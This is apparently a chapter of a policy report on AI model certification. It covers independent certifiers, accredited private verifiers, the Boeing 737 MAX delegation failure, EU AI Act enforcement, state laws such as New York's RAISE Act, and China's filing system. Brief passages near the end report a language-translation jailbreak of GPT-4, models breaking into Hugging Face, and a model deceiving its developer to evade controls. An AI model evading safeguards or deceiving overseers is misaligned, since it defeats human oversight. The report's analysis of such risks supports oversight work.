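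Outside auditors, such as Congress's Government Accountability Office or Britain's National Audit Office, could compare a certifier's internal results with what officials tell the public. This is the only one of the seven safeguards aimed directly at altered findings. Outsiders can repeat much of CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 because they can download the model and several of the tests are public, but they cannot do this for an unreleased American model. An auditor could, for example, read the file and settle in an afternoon whether CAISI's researchers thought highly of Fable's safeguards, as Anthropic claims.

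Congress would have learned of the June order at once if it had received regular reports that didn't need executive clearance. Members had to write letters instead. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified account of its policy on restricting models and gave it 30 days to reply, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Ten days later Representative Ro Khanna, also a Democrat, complained to the Commerce Department that results were no longer being published. His letter (Khanna, 2026) also cited the new evaluation of Kimi K3. A statutory report would have given members of both parties the complete list, though a legislature controlled by the president's party often has reason to ignore such a report.

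In 2026, the duties to publish and to report would have mattered more than job protection. CAISI's testers apparently kept working through three changes of leadership, but the public and Congress could no longer see much of what they found. Protection from dismissal would become more important once the body could refuse certificates.

### When an independent body is wrong

Shielding a certifier from outside instructions also makes its mistakes harder to correct. Small choices in how a test is set up can shift the result. For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI used an answer format recommended by the developer for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. On a test of dangerous skills, an error that lowered scores would make a model look safer than it is. A certifier that kept its methods secret and answered to nobody could repeat the error for years. CAISI disclosed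 the effect of the format, and also that its scores on one programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', so outsiders can check its choices. A legislature that gives testers more protection from instructions should also require them to disclose more about their methods.

Errors of judgment are harder to correct, because reasonable people disagree about what counts as one. People will blame a certifier if a model it passed causes a disaster, but few will blame it if a useful model arrives six months late. Without pressure from politicians, it may come to refuse any model it has doubts about. Its senior staff may also hold stronger views about AI risk than the public does, in either direction, and voters cannot remove them.

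These are good reasons to let elected politicians set the standard and overrule a decision in exceptional cases. British monetary policy offers a model. The Bank of England sets interest rates, but in extreme economic circumstances the Treasury can take over by an order, which it must lay before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it. A government could likewise grant a certificate that the certifier had refused, if it signed the order, published its reasons and won a vote.

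The government should have no power to change the test results. The public record would then show both the override and the finding that the model had failed, and buyers, insurers and other governments could decide which to believe. These safeguards would not stop a determined government with a loyal majority from overruling the certifier every time, but it would need a public vote and a written explanation for each override. The White House needed neither of these to quieten CAISI.

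## Private verifiers under public supervision

A government that cannot hire enough testers can accredit private firms as verifiers, have them do some of the examining of developers, and check their work. Audits of American companies already work roughly like this, and Boeing's own employees do much of the checking for its aircraft certificates. This arrangement requires fewer public staff, but a government that stops examining developers itself may lose the ability to judge the verifiers' work.

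### What stays with the government

| Link in the chain | Work left for the public body | Capacity it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Government accredits the verifier | Set criteria; judge the applicant's methods, staff and finances | Senior testers in every risk domain; people who can trace ownership and income |
| Verifier examines the developer | Secure the verifier's access; settle disputes; act on urgent warnings | Lawyers; officials who can respond within hours |
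| Government checks the verifier | Read its working papers; repeat some tests; investigate complaints; withdraw accreditation | Testers, secure computing and its own access to the models |

Accrediting verifiers takes technical knowledge because a poor biology test can look as impressive on paper as a good one. The Great American AI Act draft would let CAISI revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods became obsolete, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. CAISI could hardly judge that unless its own staff used current methods.

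Checking the verifier is the most demanding task. If a verifier reports that a model is harmless, its working papers may show that it ran every test it promised, but they will not reveal a danger it failed to look for. The government has to test the same model itself to find such a danger.

ARI would model this supervision on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But AI verifiers lack the agreed standards and century of practice that accountants have.

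The board's budget for 2026 is $362.1 million, about 24 times CAISI's. It covers far more firms than an AI supervisor would, so the gap is a poor guide to how much an AI supervisor needs. Most of the board's money comes from a fee on listed companies and brokers, but the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve the amount every year. Fee income did not protect the board from cuts, as the SEC (2026) announced that the budget fell by 9.4 per cent and the fee by 18.4 per cent.

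### Volume, speed and pay

The first argument for delegation is the volume of work. ARI expects government examiners to fall behind as they face more developers, more substantially retrained models, more risk domains and more points at which a model needs examining.

Private firms can also expand faster. A verifier with a signed contract can start recruiting the same week, without waiting for Congress to fund the hires. If three developers submit models in one month, three verifiers can evaluate them at the same time.

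The main advantage of private verifiers may be that they can offer market salaries without a change in federal pay rules. Developers would cover the cost. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it would draw on private expertise and capacity without fixing detailed technical standards in law. Fathom wants verifiers to compete, which could reward the firm that finds a better test. Several firms using different methods may also catch a danger that one government team would miss.

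These are good arguments, but for now there are few verifiers to delegate to. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that these groups need a viable business model. New verifiers would also recruit from the same small pool as everyone else. High pay might draw some people away from developers, but might equally draw the government's best testers away from the office that supervises the verifiers.

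### ARI's three phases

In ARI's first phase, government examiners would work alone. In phase two, the government and one verifier would both examine each developer in each risk domain, and the developer would choose the verifier. In phase three, two verifiers would examine each domain, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government.

The table applies this to the earlier example of 24 models a year in five risk domains.

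| Phase | Who examines | Private assessments a year | Government assessments a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Government | 0 | 120 |
| Two | Government and the developer's choice of verifier | 120 | 120 |
| Three | The developer's choice and the government's choice of verifier | 240 | A permanent share, for example 30 |

In phase two, the government would still do all its own testing, so it would need its 44 testers plus people to accredit and inspect the verifiers. In return, it would get evidence of whether each verifier is ready to work without government testers. If government testers find serious weaknesses in five models and a verifier finds none in the same five, that verifier is not ready.

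The savings come in phase three, but even then ARI would have the government carry out a share of the examinations in every domain. This would keep its staff up to date and let it reproduce verifiers' work and compare their findings with its own. ARI does not set the size of the share. If the government examined one model in four, it would make six assessments a year in each domain. A team of four would spend 24 weeks on them and have 20 weeks left for inspecting verifiers. Five such teams would need 20 people, so delegation would cut the testing staff by a little over half. At one model in ten, each team would run only two or three assessments a year, and its members would probably not stay up to date.

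The government would also permanently keep several tasks, including making every adequacy finding, running investigations prompted by an incident or a whistleblower, and setting standards for new kinds of risk. It would decide who was right when two examiners reached markedly different results. A verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

#### When to move on

A domain would move to the next phase only when an official named in the law, such as the Commerce Secretary, certified that it had enough accredited capacity under fixed criteria. Cyber testing could reach phase three while biology stayed in phase one. ARI does not specify the criteria. Capacity alone would be a poor one because it measures how many assessments verifiers can do, not how well they do them. The law should also require that verifiers' findings have matched the government's for a set period, perhaps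 two years. Otherwise an administration that wanted to save money could certify a domain early.

Going back would be harder, because a government that had cut its staff from 44 to 20 could not simply take over the verifiers' 120 assessments if they failed. It would have to stop issuing certificates in some domains or accept work it no longer trusted. A sensible government would delay most of the staff cuts until phase three had run for a few years.

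#### Keeping verifiers honest

Developers would pay for examinations through a fund run by the regulator. ARI would also rotate the verifiers and the government's own teams, restrict moves between examiners and developers, and cap the share of a verifier's income that may come from one developer.

The cap must be set carefully in such a small market. With six developers and two verifiers for each, every domain has 12 contracts. If no client may provide more than a quarter of a verifier's income, and the contracts are of equal size, each verifier needs at least four contracts, so the domain can support at most three verifiers. A cap of 10 per cent would require ten clients, and only six exist, so verifiers would need substantial income from other sources. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market, so the cap would be weakest in the early years.

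ARI might give verifiers limited protection from lawsuits, partly to attract firms to the market, while the government still examined the same domain. That protection would shrink once the public depended mainly on the verifiers' work.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation is a test case for whether a supervisor can stay competent when others do the certification work. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise private individuals and companies to make certification findings on its behalf. Boeing has an authorised unit staffed by its own employees. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS reacted to a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

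The FAA had delegated more of the work to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans at first to 79 of 91 by late 2016, according to a 2020 review by the Transportation Department's inspector general. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. The FAA's limited involvement left it unable to judge independently whether Boeing's work was adequate.

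About forty FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit. In a 2016 Boeing survey, which the House transportation committee later published, 39 per cent of respondents from the unit perceived potential undue pressure.

The FAA had kept the legal power to take back any of this work, but its staff did not understand MCAS well enough to see that they should. This supports ARI's demand for a permanent government share of the work, but it also shows that a share is not enough by itself, because the FAA kept some of the certification work and still missed the danger. A government that examines one AI model in four should therefore choose some of those models at random and look again at any model the developer changed after the verifier's tests.

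The comparison with AI is imperfect because, unlike Boeing's delegates, a verifier would not work for the company it was checking. A developer could drop a strict verifier, but it could not block promotions for the verifier's employees. Delegation also did not make American flying unsafe in general. No passenger died in an accident on a major US airline between February 2009 and April 2018, although certification was only one of many reasons for that record.

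After the crashes, the FAA took over the final inspection and certificate for every new 737 MAX. In 2020, Congress passed a law that let the FAA vet individual delegates and barred Boeing from interfering with them. In September 2025, the FAA returned part of the final sign-off to Boeing, and the two began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. This comes close to ARI's permanent share, since FAA inspectors can compare their findings with Boeing's from the other weeks. A supervisor can evidently recover some of the authority it gave up, but this took the FAA about six years, even with decades of experience.

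### Other designs

| Design | Must developers take part? | Who chooses the verifier? | Public supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI, phase three | Yes | Developer chooses one, government the other | Federal regulator |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, above $500 million in revenue | Developer | CAISI |
| Dean Ball's plan | No | Developer | A government commission |
| FAS clearinghouse | No | Clearinghouse | Federal clearinghouse |

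#### The Great American AI Act and its successor

Under the Great American AI Act draft, licensed verifiers would check whether developers follow their own frameworks and whether those frameworks are adequate, and would report to CAISI. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the audits as twice-yearly. Developers appear free to ignore their auditors' advice. This matters less for compliance, because the draft would legally require developers to follow their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day. But a developer whose auditor called its framework too weak could keep using it unchanged.

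The draft also gives verifiers immunity from claims over losses caused by a model they audited. This might persuade insurers and cautious firms to enter the market. But a careless verifier would have little to fear except losing its licence, which makes CAISI's supervision far more important. ARI warns that nothing could be worse for frontier safety than a robust market of verifiers immune from the consequences of their own negligence.

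The sponsors reworked the audit rules in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in the US House of Representatives in July. Its division of labour is almost the reverse of ARI's. A competent third party would audit compliance once a year, and it would not need a licence as long as neither it nor the developer had a financial interest in the other. Licensed verifiers would judge adequacy, the task ARI would never delegate, but only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An under secretary of commerce for AI security, whose office does not yet exist, would have only 180 days to write the licensing rules.

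Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified exceeded the acceptable level of risk, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This punishes verifiers that stay silent, but it also gives verifiers a reason to report every conceivable weakness, and important warnings might get lost among minor ones. The under secretary could counter this by requiring verifiers to rank their findings. By September the bill had not advanced, according to MLex (2026).

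#### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and certify the developers that met them. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that others caused by misusing its model, but would lose this protection if it had been reckless or deceitful. The commission could revoke the licence of a private body that ignored violations.

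This arrangement is attractive because developers would have a reason to join without being legally required to, and the private bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature could. But the bodies would also compete for developers' business, and the easiest way to win it might be a lenient standard. Revoking a body's authority to certify would invalidate the certificates of all its developers, including those that had done nothing wrong, so a commission might hesitate to do it. Much of the harm from a mistake would fall on the victims of a misused model.

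California considered a similar bargain. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when an injury occurred. Plaintiffs could have rebutted the presumption with evidence. The legislature later dropped the presumption.

#### The clearinghouse

Garcia and Siegel Singh propose another plan in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 28 September 2026). A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and collect fees from developers that opted in. It would also assign auditors to companies, so a developer could no longer pick the auditor it expected to be most lenient.

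Good evidence from outside AI supports assigning auditors centrally. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant hired and paid its own pollution auditor. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assignment alone achieved. A smoke measurement is also easier to repeat than a judgment about a safety framework.

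The Gujarat plants had to be audited, but a developer could leave the clearinghouse and hire its own auditor again, so the plan would work better alongside a law that makes audits compulsory. The Federation also presents the plan as an answer to recent Supreme Court decisions that weaken independent agencies. The plan would help somewhat, because officials could not rewrite a private auditor's report as easily as an agency's. But a president who controlled the clearinghouse could still influence which auditors received accreditation and work.

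### What governments have enacted or agreed

| Measure | What it does | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires large frontier developers to have an annual outside audit | 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Has the state set criteria for designating verifiers; no developer has to hire one | By 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Bars unregistered auditors from selling or conducting the AI audits it covers | 1 January 2029 |
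| White House accord | Encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | September 2026 |

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first American state law to require such audits, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. California began with the auditors instead, but its register doesn't have to open until a year after developers will need audits under the Illinois law. BSA, a software industry group, told MLex that California was building an auditing regime before the necessary infrastructure existed. That objection applies more to Illinois, since much of what California enacted is infrastructure.

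#### California's supervisor

Both California laws give the work to the Government Operations Agency, which handles state administration and has no record of testing frontier models. Under SB 813, the agency must decide by 2028 how to judge a verifier's expertise, staff and independence, and when to suspend or end a designation. A verifier may charge the developer market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not appropriate money or authorize the agency to charge verifiers.

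Earlier versions were more ambitious. The one summarised in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* relied on a standing commission and provided for assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Under the final law, applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether they qualify. Verifiers must report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but the law neither requires them to send the agency their findings about a model nor gives the agency access to models to repeat tests. California will therefore be able to approve verifiers but will have limited means of checking their findings. The law sensibly limits what anyone may infer from a designation. A designation is not a state endorsement of any AI system, and in a lawsuit an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

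AB 1405 adds a register, annual fees and a way for the public to report misconduct. The agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer cases to the attorney general, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the final law does not.

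The agency expected an earlier version of the register to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The upper figure equals CAISI's annual appropriation. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which could deter the small non-profits that now do much of the best work. The fees go into a dedicated fund, but the agency can spend them only after the legislature appropriates them.

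#### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could arguably satisfy that wording with a narrow test of one model, without letting anyone examine its safety practices. CNBC reported that it was still undecided how these auditors and evaluators would be funded, what access they would have and to whom they would report. The independent committee planned for January 2027 is not tasked with accrediting auditors or repeating their tests, and would need technical staff and access to the audit evidence to do either.

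Verifiers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In the weeks after companies agreed to the accord, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. The Great American AI Act draft would protect employees who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law, but an engineer who answers a verifier's question may not be reporting a violation. An accreditation law could protect truthful answers to an accredited verifier and let the public supervisor investigate retaliation.

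## States, member countries and the central authority

By 2028 Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire outside auditors, California will be approving verifiers, and an office in New York will have collected incident reports for a year. If Congress creates a federal certifier, it will have to decide what happens to these state programs. In the European Union, a developer already answers to the Commission for its model, while companies that build products on the model answer mostly to national authorities. This overlap protects the public in some parts of the work and wastes scarce experts' time in others.

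### Dividing the work

| Function | Reason to keep it local | Reason to centralise it | Probably the better level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | A state can try a stricter rule and see whether it works | Developers sell one model everywhere | Central minimum, local additions |
| Test the model | A second team may find what the first one missed | Qualified testers are scarce | Central |
| Decide on the certificate | One captured office cannot pass every model | Developers cannot look for the most lenient office | Central, with a local right to object |
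| Monitor | Local officials hear first from hospitals and schools | Patterns show up only in national data | Both |
| Penalise | A state can act when the centre will not | A developer could pay several fines for one breach | Both, with credit for fines already paid |
| Hear appeals | Local judges know local law | One reading of the standard | Central, outside the certifier |

Duplicated testing would waste the most staff. The earlier example of 24 models a year needed 44 testers. If each of the 27 EU countries repeated the tests, they would need 1,188 testers for the same 24 models. The Commission had only 36 people in its evaluation unit when its new powers began in August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A second team is worth having if it uses different methods, but a twenty-seventh would add very little.

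Dividing certification decisions among local bodies can make some errors more likely. Suppose that each of 27 bodies would wrongly pass a dangerous model 2 times in 100. If one local certificate is valid everywhere and a refused developer can apply to the next body, the model has about a 42 per cent chance of getting a certificate somewhere. If instead all 27 must agree, and each wrongly refuses a safe model 2 times in 100, there is about a 42 per cent chance that at least one will refuse it. Both figures are too high because real bodies would make many of the same mistakes, but developers would also start with the most lenient body instead of choosing at random.

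Local knowledge matters less for models than for products. Instructions for making anthrax are equally dangerous in Texas and Vermont. Languages are an exception. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating forbidden requests into languages such as Zulu, which the safeguards covered poorly. An Estonian office would be more likely than one in Brussels to notice such a gap in Estonian, and it could report the gap to the central testers without running its own testing programme.

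The best argument for local power is that the central authority can fail, as it did when CAISI reportedly had to stop publishing its assessments. If CAISI had been the only body in the country with power over frontier models, nobody else could have demanded the missing information. A state that can compel reports and impose fines offers some protection against this, even if it never tests a model.

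### Why Brussels supervises the models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products built on them. The Commission alone enforces the rules on models, while member states supervise most AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) calls this a hybrid and notes researchers' concern that member states could enforce the Act unevenly.

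The Act's preamble justifies central control of models as a way to make the best use of expertise at EU level. Central control also suits frontier models because they are the same in every member country and only a few companies make them. Hiring tools are better suited to national control because they have to fit each country's employment law and thousands of companies may sell them.

The EU's data protection law relies on national authorities to supervise global companies. The authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads on cross-border cases. Many of the largest technology companies chose Ireland, so its authority became the lead supervisor for much of the industry. Other authorities complained for years that it was slow and lenient.

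#### What Article 70 requires

Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems already on sale, and one notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that assess some systems before sale. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires the state to ensure that these authorities are independent and have adequate money, equipment and staff. Enough of the staff must be permanently available and have an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks.

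The article sets no minimum budget or headcount. Each country reviews its authorities' needs every year and reports to the Commission every two years on whether their resources are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the European AI Board, which has one representative per country and can make recommendations. If a government with three qualified officials reported that three were enough, the board could not require it to hire more.

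#### How many countries were ready

The deadline for naming the authorities was 2 August 2025, and most countries missed it.

| Month in 2026 | State of play | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March | 8 of 27 countries on the Commission's list of contact points | Marcelin |
| June | 9 had named both authorities, 12 were part of the way there, 6 had named neither | Future of Life Institute |
| November | 11 had named an authority, 10 had only a provisional decision, 6 had none | Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος |

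The June count comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act country by country. The November count comes from Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's work. The counts differ on Hungary. The June tracker lists a 2025 Hungarian decree naming a minister and the national accreditation authority, while the November report includes Hungary among the six countries with nothing in place. The Commission's list may also be out of date. A copy of the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* shows no contact point for Denmark, although Danish law had named one in 2025.

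The countries that are ready have organised themselves very differently. Cyprus gave all the work to its communications commissioner, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. The Irish bodies know their own industries, but each now needs people who understand AI. After the Commission criticised Estonia's delay, the country's justice and digital minister, Liisa Pakosta, said that central EU supervision would be the best solution, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*.

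The Commission can start an infringement procedure against a country that names no authority, and the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky has asked it to do so. The procedure is slow. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the Commission sent first letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over authorities they should have designated under the EU's deforestation law by the end of 2023. The four countries have two months to reply, and the next step is a formal opinion. At that pace, the first letters about AI authorities would go out in mid-2028.

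These delays have done little harm to the supervision of frontier models, because the Commission never depended on the member states for it. One set of the information requests it sent in August went to more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But similar delays could disrupt any plan that relies on 27 or 50 local certifiers being ready on the same day.

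#### What the Omnibus moved to the centre

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, took effect in July 2026. It gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and for those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Commission's *Article 75* lists exceptions, including critical infrastructure, the courts, banks, law enforcement and products with their own EU safety laws.

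| Invented product | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Hiring tool that OpenAI builds on its own model | AI Office |
| Hiring tool that a Spanish company builds on OpenAI's model | Spanish authority |
| Medical device that Google builds on its own model | National authorities |
| AI assistant inside a very large online platform | AI Office |

With the change, a developer no longer has to explain its model to Brussels and the chatbot it builds on that model to a national office. But who supervises a product now depends on whether the same company owns the product and the model underneath. If OpenAI bought the Spanish company, supervision of the hiring tool would pass from Madrid to Brussels, although the tool and the risk to job applicants would be the same.

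For these systems, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices during an inspection. It can also recover its costs from companies that break the rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. National authorities can carry out inspections on its behalf. They know the local procedures and can call the police if a company resists.

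The Omnibus also brings the Commission closer to a certifying role. The AI Office is now responsible for any outside assessment that the Act requires before a high-risk system in these two groups is sold. It must give the work to notified bodies, which are independent assessors approved by national authorities. The developer pays the assessor directly, and the Commission can withdraw the task at once if the assessor does it badly. These assessments cover particular systems, not the frontier models they are built on, and the rules for most high-risk systems apply only from December 2027.

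National authorities retain limited influence over the AI Office. If they suspect a system it supervises breaks the law, they can send a reasoned request, and the office has up to four months to tell them whether it will act. It must notify them before it bans a system from their market, but it does not need their consent. A national judge who authorises an inspection may check that it is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether it is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule whether the AI Office's decision was lawful.

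Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports both the AI Office and the national authorities. A small country can therefore get advice on a difficult case without hiring a specialist it would rarely need.

### Pre-emption or a federal floor

In the United States, the states acted before the federal government. ARI counts three that have passed laws on frontier safety frameworks. Congress could override such laws, which is known as pre-emption. Full pre-emption would cancel every state rule on the subject, even where no federal rule replaced it. ARI prefers a federal minimum that states could exceed. Complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well.

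| State rule | Federal rule | Full pre-emption | ARI's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents within 72 hours | 72 hours | State rule void | Federal report satisfies both |
| Report incidents within 24 hours | 72 hours | State rule void | Developer must meet both |
| Yearly outside audit | None | State rule void | State rule stands |

Supporters of pre-emption can point out that a floor lets the strictest large state set the rule for the whole country. A developer will not train a separate model for New York, so New York's legislature would in effect decide for the other 49 states. Fifty slightly different reporting forms would also take up staff time without making anyone safer.

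So far the states have limited this problem themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Three similar laws are much less of a burden than 50 unrelated ones would be. The case for pre-emption would be stronger if many more states legislated and their rules began to conflict.

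Full pre-emption is risky while the federal government has little to replace the state laws with. If Congress cancelled them and passed only H.R. 9363, which puts CAISI's current role into law, no public body in the country could use a frontier AI law to require a developer to report an incident or submit to an audit. President Trump tried to rein in the states by executive order little more than a week before Hochul signed, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so limits on state laws such as the ones in the Great American AI Act draft would have to come from Congress.

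ARI's floor would lead to arguments over what counts as equivalent. For example, federal law might require a government examination every year, while a state requires a private audit every six months. It would be unclear which rule protects people more, because the federal examiners may be better even though the private auditors come more often. ARI does not specify who would decide, so the courts probably would, after months of litigation. Congress could shorten the process by letting a named federal official rule on equivalence within a fixed period, subject to appeal.

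New York already has such a mechanism for one duty, incident reporting. Its new office may designate a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then follow the federal rule, as long as it sends New York a copy of each report at the same time. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal rule also breaks New York law. The office must cancel the designation if the federal rule is no longer substantially equivalent. The developer writes only one report, and New York has the information even if the federal government does not act on it.

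### New York's office

The RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Most of the Act's provisions cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

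| Power | What the office has |
|---|---|
| Obtain information | Ownership details, incident reports within 72 hours, and summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Write rules | Yes, including further duties to report or publish |
| Test models or demand access to them | No |
| Order fixes or halt a model | No |
| Certify models | No |
| Fine | $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |

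New York's attorney general can sue for larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The violations include a developer breaking its own safety framework. But the Act gives the attorney general's office no inspectors and no right to read a developer's logs, so it will have to rely on the developer's own reports, whistleblowers, journalists and the public to learn of violations.

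Large developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the office does not judge whether the model is safe. The daily fine adds up to only $365,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of one per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The company would also owe its unpaid share of the office's costs.

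The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. Most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If a model broke into another company next year as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, and the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The office could use its rulemaking power to ask for more.

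The law sets no budget or staff number. The department will charge large developers pro rata for the full cost of running the scheme. An office of ten people at $350,000 each, including overheads, would cost $3.5 million a year, or about $583,000 for each of six developers paying equal shares. Adding the 44 testers from the earlier example would cost another $15.4 million, or about $2.6 million per developer. The companies could afford this, but the charge may cover only duties already in the Act, and testing is not one of them.

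To turn the office into a certifier, New York would have to give it a standard, access to models and the power to issue decisions. The state could save most of the cost of testers by relying on federal or British test results and concentrating on company practices, which are closer to what a bank supervisor already examines. But it is doubtful that the state could get those results while CAISI's assessments of American models remain unpublished.

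### China's two-level review

In China, provincial and then national officials examine the same application. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for public services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under the procedure that was standard by 2025, the company tests its own model and sends the results to the internet regulator of the province where it is based, along with details of its training data, blocked keywords and test questions. Provincial officials check the file and try out the model. If they are satisfied, they forward the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China in Beijing, which conducts its own review and makes the final decision.

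Officials call this a filing, but it works much like a licence, because a company that must file cannot lawfully offer the service to the public until its filing is accepted. A company that builds an application on a model already on the national list can use a simpler registration with the provincial office. By the end of 2024, Beijing had accepted 302 services, and provincial offices had registered 105 applications.

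The standard is national. A technical document from February 2024 required at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025. Both deal mainly with content, including political content, and a model could pass without anyone testing how well it can attack computer networks.

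The Chinese system's division of labour has strengths. Provincial offices filter out weak applications, simple products do not take up time in Beijing, and a lenient province cannot put a model on the market by itself. But the company waits for two reviews, and the provincial and central offices belong to the same hierarchy under the Communist Party. A province can catch technical mistakes, but it is unlikely to resist when the political leadership in Beijing wants a model approved or blocked.

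### Holding a local body to account

A central authority that lets local bodies certify models needs a way to correct those bodies. The methods differ mostly in how much freedom the local bodies keep.

| Instrument | What the central authority does | What the local body still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Collects figures and decisions | All its decisions |
| Audit | Reads files and repeats some tests | Its decisions, though it must defend its methods |
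| Review | Changes a decision or sends it back | The first decision, but not the last |
| Taking over | Removes one case | Every other case |
| Withdrawing recognition | Ends the body's authority | Nothing |

Reporting takes little effort and reveals inactivity. The AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to report to the Commission every year and to tell it about each measure they adopt. If one authority refuses no applications in three years while its neighbours refuse a tenth of theirs, somebody should ask why, because the figures alone cannot show whether it is lenient or gets better applicants.

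A central authority can audit a state's certification work, but only if its auditors are good enough to repeat that work. American nuclear regulation is a useful model. About 40 states license most of the radioactive materials that hospitals and factories use, under agreements with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission licenses reactors itself. It reviews each state's programme every few years, and it can suspend or end an agreement and take the work back. A similar division in AI would leave frontier models to the central authority and let states certify products built on them.

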